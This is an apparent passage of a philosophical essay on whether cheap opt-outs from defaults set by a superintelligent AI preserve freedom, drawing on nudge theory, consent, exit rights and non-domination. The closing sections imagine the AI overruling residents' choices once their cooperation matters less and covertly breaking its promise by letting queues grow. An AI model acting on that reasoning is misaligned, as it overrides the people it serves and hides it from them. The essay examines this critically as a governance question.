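An agent that fills in forms removes the mechanical cost of leaving but not the information cost. More people might then leave without knowing whether they will gain, like those in Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's example who abandoned the Low default although it suited most of them. An agent that also compared the plans could prevent this, but only if it had good information about them and no stake in which one the person chose. An agent supplied by the default-setter might have such a stake. No agent could help the resident whose appointments come later because she left.

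## Does cheap opting out preserve freedom?

If software agents took over the forms and phone calls, leaving an AI's default could cost a resident almost nothing. Libertarian paternalists would conclude that she keeps her freedom of choice, however many defaults the AI sets for her. Their argument is short:

1. Somebody has to choose a default, because something must happen to people who do nothing.
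2. A default leaves every option open.
3. Leaving the default costs little.
4. Setting a default therefore preserves freedom of choice.

Sunstein and Thaler reason this way when they call libertarian paternalism "relatively weak and nonintrusive" and expect even committed libertarians to accept automatic enrolment in a pension. Sunstein's examples of "one-click paternalism" in *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic* are a phone setting and a car rental contract, which customers can change with a click or the stroke of a pen.

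Most defaults are harder to leave than a phone setting. Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy to avoid, but Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, notes that they admit having no "clear definition of 'easily avoided'". Without one, nobody can say whether people remain free to opt out when doing so takes a ten-minute form, or whether a patient in pain is as free to do so as a healthy one.

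### Somebody has to choose a default

Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, accepts that institutions that need a default can still avoid using it to steer people. He grants that officials who expect to judge badly could drop optional campaigns and, wherever practical, ask people to choose for themselves. He rejects this as a general rule because it would also stop governments from warning people about smoking or texting while driving. He prefers to weigh advantages and disadvantages case by case.

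A particular default can be unjustified even when some default is necessary. Sunstein imagines a government that counts everyone who stays at home on election day as voting for the incumbent. There has to be some rule for nonvoters, every candidate is still on the ballot, and anyone can escape the default by voting, but the rule is plainly unacceptable. Sunstein says the motive makes it so, because a government may not use the voting rules to entrench itself. He is probably right, but that means a default can meet every condition in the argument and still be wrong.

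An AI can also hold back more than the argument suggests. Nobody has to assign a healthy adult a job. Leaving her to find one herself is still a default, because it is what happens if she does nothing, but it does not push her towards any particular job.

### Every option stays open

Saghai makes this premise precise by saying that an influence preserves a person's set of options if the set is the same as before the influence began, or larger. An AI that puts a resident in one medical plan and leaves the others available on the same terms passes this test.

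The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think that freedom also requires control over one's own judgement. Collins quotes their comparison of two people in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. A driver who unhappily wears a seat belt because the law coerces her has still chosen to wear it, although from a limited set of options. Someone who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message has not chosen in the same way, even though nobody would punish him for stopping. Hausman and Welch find shaping people's choices "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it weakens their control over their own evaluations. They write more cautiously, in a passage quoted in Gingerich's *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (2015), that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing".

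Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, objects to the charge that nudges exploit people's biases. A satnav helps drivers who have no bias, and a default saves trouble for people who reason well. He prefers to say that nudges "take account of" biases, but he accepts that defaults work partly through inertia, which he calls a bias. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly says that paternalistic nudges are meant to correct flaws in people's deliberation but rely on the mechanisms that produce those flaws.

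A resident can think about a default, unlike a subliminal message. If she does so and stays, Hausman and Welch's objection has little force against the default. If she is in the plan only because she never got round to thinking about it, her judgement has played no more part than that of someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message, and the availability of other plans doesn't change that.

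Options can also disappear while a person does nothing. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a "fecund" option, one that leads to many others. A choice between universities opens up different careers, unlike a choice between brands of toothpaste. Saghai thinks removing options like toothpaste brands can even make people freer, because it clears their minds of trivia.

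This distinction makes some defaults more serious than they first appear. Suppose the AI makes a 25-year-old a laboratory technician, and she could leave with one click to train as a surgeon. At 45 she can still leave with the same effort, but it may be too late for her to become a surgeon. A comparison of her options just before and just after the AI assigned the job would show no loss.

### Leaving costs little

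Sunstein suggests ranking paternalistic measures from soft to hard by the size of the costs they impose, including psychological ones. He also offers a simpler test, which counts a measure as soft if it imposes no material cost. The two can give different results. If the AI sent a resident a message so frightening that she dared not leave her plan, the message would be soft by the simpler test but fairly hard on the scale. A one-cent fine for smoking would be soft on the scale because the cost is trivial, but it fails the simpler test because the cost is material.

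It is also unclear how the simpler test would classify a two-hour form. Sunstein classifies hiding cigarettes so that customers have to ask for them as soft paternalism, although he notes that this takes them time and effort. The scale is better for judging an AI's defaults because it includes both hours and fear, but it doesn't define where freedom ends.

Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, attacks the premise more directly by separating the nominal ability to reverse a nudge from the effective ability. A resident is nominally able to leave if the rules permit it and the procedure is simple, but she is effectively able to leave only if she would manage it if she wanted to. Rebonato argues that this gap matters more the stronger people's biases are, and libertarian paternalists maintain that they are very strong. They recommend defaults because inertia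 keeps people in them, but inertia also keeps in people who would rather leave. At a large American company, all the employees who planned to save more could nominally raise their savings rate, but only about one in eight did.

Sunstein concedes much of this. He writes that the objection "has unquestionable force" and that easy reversibility might seem "a bit of rhetoric, even a fraud". He gives the example of people who let a magazine subscription renew even though they no longer enjoy the magazine, and he accepts that a self-interested or malevolent government could easily use defaults to move people in the direction it wanted.

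He still thinks the freedom to opt out is a real safeguard. People will reject a default pension that leaves them too little pay to live on, and many will switch out of a health plan that serves them very badly. He also thinks that opting out protects people when officials make mistakes, which a ban doesn't do, and that people who distrust governments should worry about bans first.

The evidence supports Sunstein about defaults that hurt people quickly and visibly. Most German workers in mini-jobs turned down a pension that took money from their next pay packet. But high fees in a pension fund may cost someone far more over thirty years without making any month noticeably worse. Sunstein gives high fees as an example of a default that the right to opt out does not excuse.

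The model of procrastination gives an estimate of how much an easy exit protects a resident. If she counts later benefits at 70% of their value, she leaves only when each day of staying costs her more than three sevenths of the value of the effort of leaving. If leaving means filling in a form that takes £5 worth of effort, she will tolerate a default that costs her up to £2.14 a day, or about £780 a year. If it means a click that takes 10p worth of effort, the limit falls to about 4p a day, or £16 a year.

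Easy exit therefore protects even people who procrastinate, by limiting how badly a default can treat them before they leave. But it protects them only if they know what the default is costing them. Someone who wrongly believes her plan is the best one won't leave it, however easy leaving is. The limit also applies to each default separately, so a default-setter that kept 300 defaults just below it could cost a procrastinator nearly £4,700 a year, even though she could leave any of them with a click.

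Defaults can also look better than they are when compared with bans. Sunstein quotes the economist Edward Glaeser, who argues that the public can see and judge a tax or a ban, while softer measures are harder to control. Sunstein replies that governments should publish their nudges and open them to comment in advance, as American agencies often have. But he accepts that people may pay less attention to a published default than to a ban. If an AI banned every medical plan but one, people would protest, but it could steer most of them into the same plan with a default that few ever discussed.

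### Easy resistibility

Saghai tries to say exactly when an influence leaves people free, even if it works without much thought on their part. By this account, an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it keeps the set of options intact and people can easily resist it. A person can easily resist an influence when three conditions hold:

- She is capable of becoming aware of the pressure on her.
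- She is capable of stopping herself from doing what the pressure inclines her to do.
- Neither the influence nor her circumstances make it much harder for her to use those two abilities.

Saghai reserves the word "nudge" for influences that meet this standard and calls the others "behavioural prods". Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge. A television drug advertisement is a prod if it shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out the side effects, because the pictures make it hard to take in the words. Researchers also used a prod when they gave people a false memory of having loved asparagus as children, after which those people reported liking it more and being willing to pay more for it. The lie that a resident's doctor has retired would fail the standard for the same reason, even if opting out took only the press of a button.

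The third condition rules out the most. Saghai lists circumstances that weaken people's resistance, including stress, fatigue, anxiety, lack of time and submission to perceived authority. Someone who has just fallen ill may face most of these at once, and a superintelligence would be an authority to nearly everyone. For public policy, Saghai asks whether the average person in a group could resist, so a medical default might pass even if the sickest residents could not resist it. Governments have to rely on averages because they cannot assess everyone, but that reason does not apply to an AI that can predict how each resident will respond.

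An influence can be both highly effective and easy to resist, though this is commonly disputed. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, report that some philosophers treat a nudge's effectiveness as evidence that it is hard to resist, or even as what makes it so. But whether people can resist depends on what would happen if they wanted to. Suppose the AI books boiler inspections for 100 residents on a Tuesday and 95 keep the appointment. Perhaps only five minded the day, and all of them changed it. Or perhaps 40 minded and only five managed to change it. The default is equally effective in both cases, but it is easy to resist only in the first.

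This answers the objection, but the account covers fewer people than it seems to. Saghai accepts that the test does not apply to someone who had no relevant preference, goal or belief beforehand, because she has no wish that the influence could override. An influence that shapes her wishes from scratch therefore isn't a nudge in this sense, though it may not control her either. However, Sunstein and Thaler defend steering largely by arguing that people often have no firm preferences for a planner to respect. Saghai's test cannot show that the default left those people free. They may also come to like whatever they are given, as some of the Afghan savers seem to have done.

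Procrastinators are a difficult case too. A resident who has meant for months to change her plan knows about the default and can press the button. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin objected that Saghai had blurred the difference between having an ability and using it. Saghai revised his test so that an influence must neither weaken the abilities people need to resist it nor seriously interfere with their relatively effortless use. It is doubtful that a default interferes with anything when it merely lets someone keep putting things off. The default could therefore pass Saghai's test even if the resident lacks what Rebonato calls effective ability. Rebonato's standard is better for judging whether people can get what they want, because it depends on whether they would succeed.

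In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, Bovens doubts that the ability to stop oneself matters in the way Saghai supposes. A campaign might be so successful that people who used to eat a Big Mac for breakfast can no longer face one, even if they try. Saghai would have to call it a prod, but Bovens sees nothing wrong with it. Bovens also sees no loss of freedom if, after a campaign, parents who used to hit their children in anger can no longer bring themselves to do it.

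Bovens does not accept every effective method. If a government announced that it was inserting subliminal images into television programmes and listed them on a website, viewers could find out about the pressure, but they would still be upset if the images led them to become organ donors or have smaller families. Bovens suspects that what matters is whether people take part in changing their own inclinations. In a cafeteria, they come to like fruit by choosing it, even if its position affects the choice. By that standard, a default is more troubling than the cafeteria, because a resident can grow used to her plan without choosing it.

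### Must people notice an influence to resist it?

Many writers argue that institutions should tell people about nudges because people can't easily resist an influence they are unable to notice. De Marco and Douglas reject this reason, though not necessarily the policy. In their example, a chief executive named Giovanni wants his staff to buy the more expensive and less healthy snacks, so he has the company cafeteria put them at eye level without telling anyone. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and takes it. He resists the nudge easily, even though he doesn't know that the position of food affects people or that anybody arranged it for that purpose, and may have no easy way of finding out.

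De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, a dieting colleague whom the display does tempt, to answer the objection that Jacob had nothing to resist because he never felt tempted. She reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves the snack behind. In another version, she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud, and her craving fades. She knows no more about Giovanni's scheme than Jacob does.

De Marco and Douglas argue that a person can resist a nudge without knowing about it, as long as she intentionally does something contrary to what it was meant to make her do. A stubborn critic might say that she must also intend to defy the nudge, which is impossible without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas answer with the example of a cafeteria that gently promotes salad. A customer who is unaware of the promotion easily takes the pudding she would have taken anyway. If resisting required an intention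 to defy the nudge, she could not easily resist it, and anyone who thinks nudges must be easy to resist would have to object strongly to the salad promotion. That is hard to believe, so resistance in the critic's sense cannot be what matters morally.

Saghai could accommodate Jacob's case. In replying to earlier critics, Saghai allowed that people can recognise a conflict between their goals and their behaviour without being conscious of it, much as habit can keep someone on a diet without deliberation. Jacob would then need only to register that the snack doesn't fit his goal. But the condition would no longer require him to be capable of noticing the pressure, so Saghai would have conceded De Marco and Douglas's main point.

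Jacob's case only partly applies to defaults. He was standing at a counter and had to pick something. A default takes effect when a person does nothing, so she may never reach the point of choosing. De Marco and Douglas distinguish three things a person might know: what the arrangement is, what effect it has on people, and whether somebody set it up to have that effect. Jacob lacks the second and third kinds of knowledge, but he can see the food. A resident can opt out of a medical plan without knowing that defaults influence people or why the AI chose this plan, but she must know that she is in it and that there are other plans. The German pension default had the largest effect on workers who lacked this kind of knowledge.

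The AI's intentions matter less than this basic knowledge. In a blog post, De Marco imagines a manager who tosses a coin to decide where to put the salad. Nobody is trying to influence the customers, yet the salad's position affects them just as much as if somebody were. Likewise, if the procedure for leaving were the same, a resident whose plan was chosen at random would find it no easier to leave than one whose plan the AI had picked with care.

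Telling people why a default was chosen can make them less likely to opt out. De Marco and Douglas describe an employer that enrols its staff in a pension and tells them it did so to raise their savings. Some employees may take this as a credible recommendation and stay enrolled. Hausman and Welch want governments to inform people about such efforts even if that makes the efforts less effective, but Sunstein cites experiments in which disclosing a default generally did not reduce its effect. De Marco and Douglas consider the evidence limited.

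De Marco and Douglas count such cases as harder to resist, but the employees may be no less free. If the employer's reasons are true and good, and they persuade an employee who thinks them over, she stays because she agrees. Saghai holds that persuasion by reasons involves no control, even when the reasons are overwhelming. Judging an AI's honesty by whether more people leave after it explains itself would therefore be a mistake.

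Good reasoning does not fully protect people, though. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) warns that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' own ends. An AI that knew exactly how a resident weighs evidence could show her only true facts, in an order that reliably led her to stay. The AI would then have decided the result even though she reasoned well from what she saw.

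### Is it libertarian?

Gregory Mitchell responded to Sunstein and Thaler in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron* (2005). He emphasized that giving people more choice may conflict with getting them to choose better. A planner who cares about both has to decide which comes first when they conflict.

Sunstein and Thaler usually justify the freedom to opt out by its effect on welfare. They would offer people more options if doing so did more good than harm, and they think it would be "fanatical" to let autonomy override the consequences in the cases they discuss. They say people should in general be free to opt out, and they expect this to satisfy anyone who values autonomy. A libertarian, however, would say people have a right to opt out even if they use it badly. Saghai sees no reason to adopt the libertarian standard, which would treat ordinary dealings between people as assaults on freedom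 unless they had expressly consented to them.

Whether people can count on being able to opt out matters more than what the doctrine is called. Sunstein distinguishes people who value choice as one part of a good life from people who value it for its own sake. He replies to the first group that the gains from steering may outweigh their frustration. He suggests to the second, in what he calls a perhaps reckless response, that autonomy may be only a rule of thumb, useful because respecting it generally makes people better off.

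If he is right about that, the exit is secure only while the calculation behind it favors keeping it. Human planners have a strong reason to keep it because they know they make mistakes. An AI that made very few mistakes would have less reason, and if it found that residents who left usually regretted it, the same calculation might favor closing the exit. People who want a guaranteed way out therefore need a reason for it that doesn't depend on the planner making mistakes.

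### The burden of choosing

Sunstein's last reply is that a life without defaults would be less free. Few people want to decide how to clean their tap water, what safety equipment trains should carry or which medicine treats a sore throat. If they had to, they would have little time left for what they care about. He quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who says the rich have many decisions made for them and are on the right track if they do nothing, while most of the poor are on the wrong track if they do nothing. Sunstein adds that busy people exercise their agency when they rely on a default.

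People do not always gain much by choosing for themselves. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which employees compared the likely retirement income from three unlabelled investment portfolios: their own, the average of their colleagues' choices and the median of those choices. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This suggests that most would have lost little by letting somebody else choose, although the study measured their satisfaction with the results, not their freedom.

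The reply works against anyone who would abolish defaults, but it doesn't justify making them hard to leave. A resident who can opt out with a click still doesn't have to decide anything unless she wants to. The reply also assumes that the people who rely on defaults have some influence over them. Sunstein notes that people can influence those who arrange their choices by voting and by taking their business elsewhere, but neither would have much effect on a single AI that set every default. Some philosophers would say that people who rely on such an AI are at its mercy and therefore unfree, even if it treats them well.

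The shortage of time that makes defaults valuable also makes the right to refuse them less useful. A resident with 300 defaults could opt out of all of them in five minutes, at one second each. But checking whether each one suits her would take fifteen full working weeks, at two hours each, so she has to trust the AI on most of them.

How much this matters depends on which defaults she leaves unexamined. Saghai thinks some health choices, such as certain decisions about reproduction and the end of life, are so central to running one's own life that other people should influence them as little as possible, but would let public authorities use influences stronger than a nudge on many everyday choices. An AI could likewise ask a resident what she wants in the few matters that shape her life most, and keep picking the delivery day for her groceries. She could decide which matters those are, but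 the AI would still need a default list for residents who never made one.

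## When staying counts as consent, and who controls the way out

An AI that lets residents refuse its defaults might claim that everyone who stays has consented. Governments have long made the same claim about people who remain in a country, and philosophers have argued over it since the seventeenth century. The comparison is close because most people get their country without doing anything, just as the resident gets a medical plan.

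### Locke and Hume on staying put

The English philosopher John Locke held that only consent can put a free person under a government. Few people promise obedience in words, so he argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory gives tacit consent to its laws. Owning land there is enough, and so is lodging there for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

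This consent commits people to fairly little. They must obey the laws while they are in the country. A landowner's obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of his land, so if he sells it he may join another country or help to found one on unoccupied land. A foreigner can live quietly under a government all his life without becoming a member of the society. Locke requires an express promise for membership, and that promise normally binds for life. He also denies that parents can promise on behalf of their children.

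On these terms, a resident who uses her default plan has to follow its rules about appointments until she leaves. She has not endorsed the AI's authority to assign plans, and if her parents once voted for that authority, their vote does not bind her. Locke also assumes that people who leave have somewhere else to go, which they would not have if one AI set the defaults everywhere.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that staying in a country is usually poor evidence of consent to its government. He called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government but thought that governments had hardly ever had it. He asked whether anyone could seriously say that a poor peasant is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared this to saying that a man on a ship consents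 to the captain's rule by staying aboard, although others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

The man on the ship objects that nobody asked him before he boarded and that he cannot get off alive. Suppose the ship docks the next morning, and the captain tells him where it is bound and offers him the fare home. If he stays, he has arguably agreed to the voyage, even though he did not choose to board. An AI that assigns a plan without asking could therefore still gain the resident's consent later. But staying counts as consent only if the man is awake while the ship is in harbour. Similarly, a resident who has never noticed that she has a plan does not consent to it by keeping it.

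Hume adds that people consent by staying only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so he finds it absurd to treat their staying as consent. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. The nearest equivalent would be someone who read the AI's terms abroad and then moved to a place where its defaults apply. Children who grew up with those defaults, and who think of them as no more a matter of choice than the weather, would be the weakest case.

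Willing acceptance is not enough for consent either. When Parliament changed the royal succession in the revolution of 1688, a majority of about seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million were content with the result, but he asked whether they had been given any choice. Likewise, a resident may be content with a plan that the AI would never have let her leave, but her contentment did not authorise the AI to put her on it.

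One objection to Hume is that a terrible alternative does not always cancel consent. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly agree to it. But she agrees explicitly when the surgeon asks, whereas the passenger only stays on the ship. He would stay whether or not he agreed with the captain, because leaving means jumping into the ocean. Difficulty in leaving therefore undermines consent inferred from silence much more than explicit consent, and consent to a default is inferred from silence.

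### Formal and realistic rights to leave

Political theorists have had a similar argument about people born into strict religious and cultural groups, some of which give women less say than men or limit what children learn. They disagree about whether outsiders should avoid interfering with such a group as long as its members are allowed to leave.

Chandran Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a group's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, and that a formal right to leave is enough to protect them. In his view, the cost of leaving may affect what a member decides, but not whether she is free to decide it. This is more plausible than it may sound. An executive who would give up an enormous salary by resigning has a very high exit cost, yet nobody would call her a prisoner. Kukathas does require, in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), that there be a wider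 society open to people who leave.

A formal right to leave can be worth little in practice. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, German princes settled the religion of their territories, and subjects who would not accept it could emigrate, but only after paying off their debts to the prince, which some could not afford to do. The political philosopher Brian Barry gives this example in an essay reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003). He complains that modern defenders of group autonomy also stress the right to leave without insisting that people be able to use it.

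Susan Moller Okin made that demand on behalf of women in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up expecting to depend on their families, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Okin thinks a right to leave is realistic only if people have enough education to live elsewhere, know the alternatives and have somewhere to go. She also thinks leaving is a poor substitute for fair treatment, since a woman may love her culture and should not have to give it up to escape injustice. The resident could make the same complaint if her only remedy for bad treatment in the plan were to leave a doctor she liked.

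In *The Right to Exit Religion*, Rothschild (2025) treats the right to exit as including the ability to join a new community of one's choosing as well as leave the old one. The study examines Hasidic schooling and custody disputes in New York and finds that the ability to leave can be illusory in practice, and that the state and its courts sometimes make leaving harder. Because it covers only one community, it cannot show how common the problem is. Still, a parent who fears losing her children in court has a powerful reason to stay, even if no rule of her community forbids her to leave.

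The Amish, a Christian group that keeps apart from much of modern life, seem to do better. Mazie (2005) reports in *Consenting Adults?* that at 16, young people are freed from the church's rules for a year or more and can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music. They then have to decide whether to join, and actively joining is better evidence of consent than silence. But many of them left school after the eighth grade, at about 14, as the US Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). A girl can learn something about life outside from a year of cars and parties, but she will not be qualified to become a nurse there. Similarly, if the resident tried another medical plan for a month, she would find out how long she waits for an appointment but probably not how well the plan treats cancer.

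Okin's standard raises the question of how much a person must have before she counts as able to leave. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh goes further than Okin and argues that a course of action is not an opportunity for someone who lacks the "cultural disposition" to take it. Barry replies that a member of a sect that forbids every book but the Bible has the same opportunity to read as anyone else who is literate and can get to a library. Barry's view is more convincing, because by Parekh's standard a contented believer has no opportunity to leave simply because she would never want to. But Barry's example assumes literacy, and a group can keep its members from learning to read. The reasonable standard is to require the abilities and information a person needs to leave, but not the inclination.

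Some people stay because leaving has never occurred to them. *Enabling Exit* proposes that religious associations with legal exemptions give a membership contract to people who work for them, live in them or donate to them. The contract would state the right to leave, which should make leaving less "unthinkable". It would also give members a basis for contesting unreasonable economic costs. An AI could similarly send each resident a yearly notice listing her current plan, the alternatives and what she would lose by switching.

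### Which costs are unfair

Research on people who leave religions has mostly studied who they are, why they go and how they fare afterwards. Bok (2025), in *Religious Exit Costs*, finds little systematic theory about the costs themselves. Barry had proposed a classification in *Culture and Equality* (2001), which sorts costs by whether anyone could remove them and whether anyone has a right to impose them:

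- **Intrinsic costs** are part of what leaving means. A Catholic whom the Church expels loses its sacraments, and no government can give them back.
- **Associative costs** come from other people using their own freedom. Her former friends may stop inviting her to dinner.
- **External costs** are losses that others have no right to impose. An employer of the same faith may not sack her for leaving.

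Barry lets a church run itself as autocratically as it likes, provided the worst it can do to those who disobey is expel them. It may not call on the state to punish them, and those who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses".

Property is harder to classify. The Hutterites, a Christian group that farms in colonies, own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two expelled members sued for a share of their colony's assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused them. Their loss could be intrinsic, because nobody in such a colony has a share to take away, or external, because they had worked for the colony and got nothing for it. The answer depends on what they were entitled to in the first place, which the classification does not settle. The same problem arises when a resident changes plan and loses ten years' seniority on a waiting list.

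Barry tolerates associative costs because he values people's freedom to choose their company, but he limits that freedom where people depend on a service. A private bus company may not make black passengers sit at the back. An AI that allocates everyone's housing and medicine is much more like the bus company, or a government, than like the former friends. It could not defend giving leavers worse care by claiming the freedom that friends have to drop them.

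The table applies the three views to the three versions of the resident's medical plan. The verdicts are inferences from the general positions.

| How she leaves | Kukathas | Okin | Barry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | She is free to leave | She can leave if she understands the alternatives and another plan will take her | Acceptable, since she loses only what the old plan alone could give her |
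| Two hours of forms and phone queues | She is free to leave | She can leave only if she has the time, health and reading ability | An identity check is acceptable, but the rest is a gratuitous loss |
| One click, then longer waits | She is free to leave | She has nowhere suitable to go | Unacceptable, because the extra wait is a penalty |

Kukathas's column may be too generous to the AI, even by his own standard. If the AI runs all the plans, a resident who switches plans has not left the AI, just as a believer who moves to another parish has not left her church. The wider society that Kukathas requires would have to include doctors whom the AI did not assign or pay, and people would have to be able to find them.

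### An exit that someone else can close

Rulers can also forbid people to leave. Hume mentions a Roman knight whom the emperor Tiberius's government treated as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians. He adds that a prince might have a good reason to ban emigration, such as keeping his country from emptying, but that the ban would still take away his subjects' freedom of choice.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say those subjects were unfree before the prince forbade anything. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. The standard example of domination without interference is a slave whose kind master never gives orders. The slave does what he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit has also compared choices to doors, and says freedom requires that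 every door be open and that no doorkeeper could shut one at will. Locke had already described natural freedom as acting without "asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man".

Pettit argues that a power is worth worrying about even if nobody uses it, because people who know about it have a reason to keep its holder happy. The resident might stop complaining about her doctor, or praise the AI in surveys, in case it starts to find her requests tiresome. If flattery keeps the AI from blocking her exit, she can still leave, but it would be strange to say that flattery had made her free.

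Non-domination is separate from ease of exit. Suppose one resident can leave with one click, but the AI could disable that option tonight. Another has to fill in a twenty-minute form, but a court guarantees the procedure and the AI cannot change it. The second resident's exit takes more effort but is more secure. The click may even make the default easy to resist in Saghai's sense, but only for as long as the AI keeps it available.

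Interference does not dominate a person who controls it. Pettit imagines someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend is following his instructions. Similarly, a ten-day wait before changing plan would dominate a resident if the AI imposed it and could make it a hundred days, but not if she had asked for the wait and could cancel the arrangement with notice.

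### Whether nudging can meet the standard

Andreas Schmidt takes up this worry about governments in *The Power to Nudge* (2017). A government that designs people's choices seems to have the sort of power Pettit objects to. Schmidt replies that it need not impose an alien will on anyone if its nudges are transparent and citizens control them democratically, and he thinks workable institutions could secure both. He adds that private companies already nudge people in ways that nobody controls and few notice. Public nudges can counteract some of this, so a government that gave up nudging might leave its citizens more at the mercy of others.

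Schmidt's answer would apply to an AI if residents could find out how it chooses defaults, vote to change them and forbid it to close the exit. The vote would have to prevail even when the AI disagreed, because a vote that the AI merely chose to respect would still depend on its permission. Majority control might also fail to protect individuals, since a majority could vote to close an exit that only a few people use. Pettit therefore wants people to be able to contest public decisions, for instance in court, as well as vote on them. The AI also must not be the voters' main source of opinions about itself, or it could win the vote without breaking any rule.

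Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could ever meet this standard. Any group strong enough to stop the AI from closing the exit might also be strong enough to close it themselves. Even without a government, enough neighbours acting together could overpower any one person. If the mere ability to interfere makes others unfree, then everyone is always unfree, and we cannot use the standard to distinguish a good society from a bad one.

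Pettit can answer part of this, because he holds that only an agent can dominate. Ten thousand neighbours who have never organised are not an agent. To act as one, they would have to find each other, agree, and trust each other to turn up. But an army is already an agent, so his answer does not cover every guardian. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree, depending on how many people would have to agree to close the exit and how much they would lose by closing it. A single AI that could close the exit with one decision and lose nothing is near the worst case by that measure. Simpson's objection is strong against a demand for perfect independence, but it gives the AI's residents little reason to feel secure.

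Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue instead that another party's power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that the party is likely to use it. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of closing the exit, the chance that it will do so within 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the 40-year chance is about 0.4%. On this account, residents with a very reliable AI are almost completely free, while Pettit would still compare them to the slave with a kind master.

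Both sides can still agree to check who controls the opt-out, even if one cares only about the probability. That probability depends on the AI's motives, now and after any later changes to it, and those are hard to observe in a system that can predict what would reassure people. It is easier to find out who is technically and legally able to disable the opt-out.

### A promise not to overrule

Residents who cannot take this power from the AI might ask it to promise not to use that power. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy study such promises by bosses to subordinates in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and that no court will enforce a promise not to. The promise can still hold if the boss would lose enough future cooperation by breaking it.

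A simplified version of the model shows how. An engineer looks for new projects, and she likes every project she finds. Half of them would earn her boss 10 units and the other half would lose him 4. If he vetoes the bad ones, she has less reason to search and finds a project in only 30% of months. If he promises to approve everything and she believes him, she finds one in 80%. His average monthly results are:

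- with vetoes: 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5
- with the promise: 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4) = 2.4

The promise is worth 0.9 a month to him, but one day she brings him a bad project. By vetoing it he would save 4 units at once, and she would never believe him again. Call his immediate gain *g*, his monthly loss afterwards *L*, and the monthly rate at which he discounts the future *r*. A loss of *L* every month from next month on is worth *L*/*r* today, so he keeps his promise only if

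*g* ≤ *L*/*r*.

At a rate of 10%, the future loss is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is more than 4, so he approves the project. At 30%, the loss is only 3, so he vetoes it. A boss who expects to leave the firm soon behaves like one with a high rate.

The boss's temptation to veto projects also depends on what he knows, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy emphasise. If he could not tell good projects from bad ones in advance, he would expect each to be worth 3 units to him and would not be tempted to veto any. A superintelligence that could foresee the outcome of each resident's change of plan would be tempted far more often than an ordinary administrator.

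Suppose the AI has promised never to block a resident from leaving her plan. It foresees that leaving will damage one woman's health, and it values preventing that at 10 units. Residents who trust the promise tell the AI frankly about their symptoms, which is worth 1 unit a month to it. Discounted at 1% a month, their frankness is worth 1/0.01 = 100 units in total. The AI would lose that by breaking its promise, so it lets her go. Now suppose sensors start to give the AI nearly everything that residents used to tell it, so their frankness is worth only 0.05 units a month, or 5 units in total. The AI cares about her health exactly as much as before, but preventing the damage is now worth more to it than her neighbours' frankness, so it blocks her.

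At that point the AI would still let people make any change whose harm it valued at 5 units or less. It might approve thousands of harmless requests and block only the few it thought seriously harmful, which would often be the ones that mattered most to the people making them. So a long record of approved requests would be weak evidence that the AI would keep its promise when a resident badly wanted to do something it thought was a mistake.

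Residents also have to find out that the AI has broken its promise. They will hear of an open refusal, but if the AI lets the phone queue grow instead, perhaps only one such case in twenty will come to light. Even while residents' frankness is worth 1 unit a month, the AI's expected loss from cheating is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is too little to protect the woman. Residents must also be able to carry out the threat. Someone who needs the AI's medicine will keep describing her symptoms even after it has cheated her neighbour, so the promise weakens as residents come to depend on the AI, as well as when the AI stops depending on them.

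When the AI needs nothing from residents, *L* is zero, and any gain *g* from overruling them is enough to break a promise that rests on cooperation alone. The AI might still keep its word because it values honesty or people's freedom to choose. If it considers breaking the promise bad by an amount *h*, the promise holds as long as *g* is no greater than *h*. *h* could be large and might protect residents better than their usefulness ever did, but they would be relying entirely on the AI's character, much as the slave relies on his master's.

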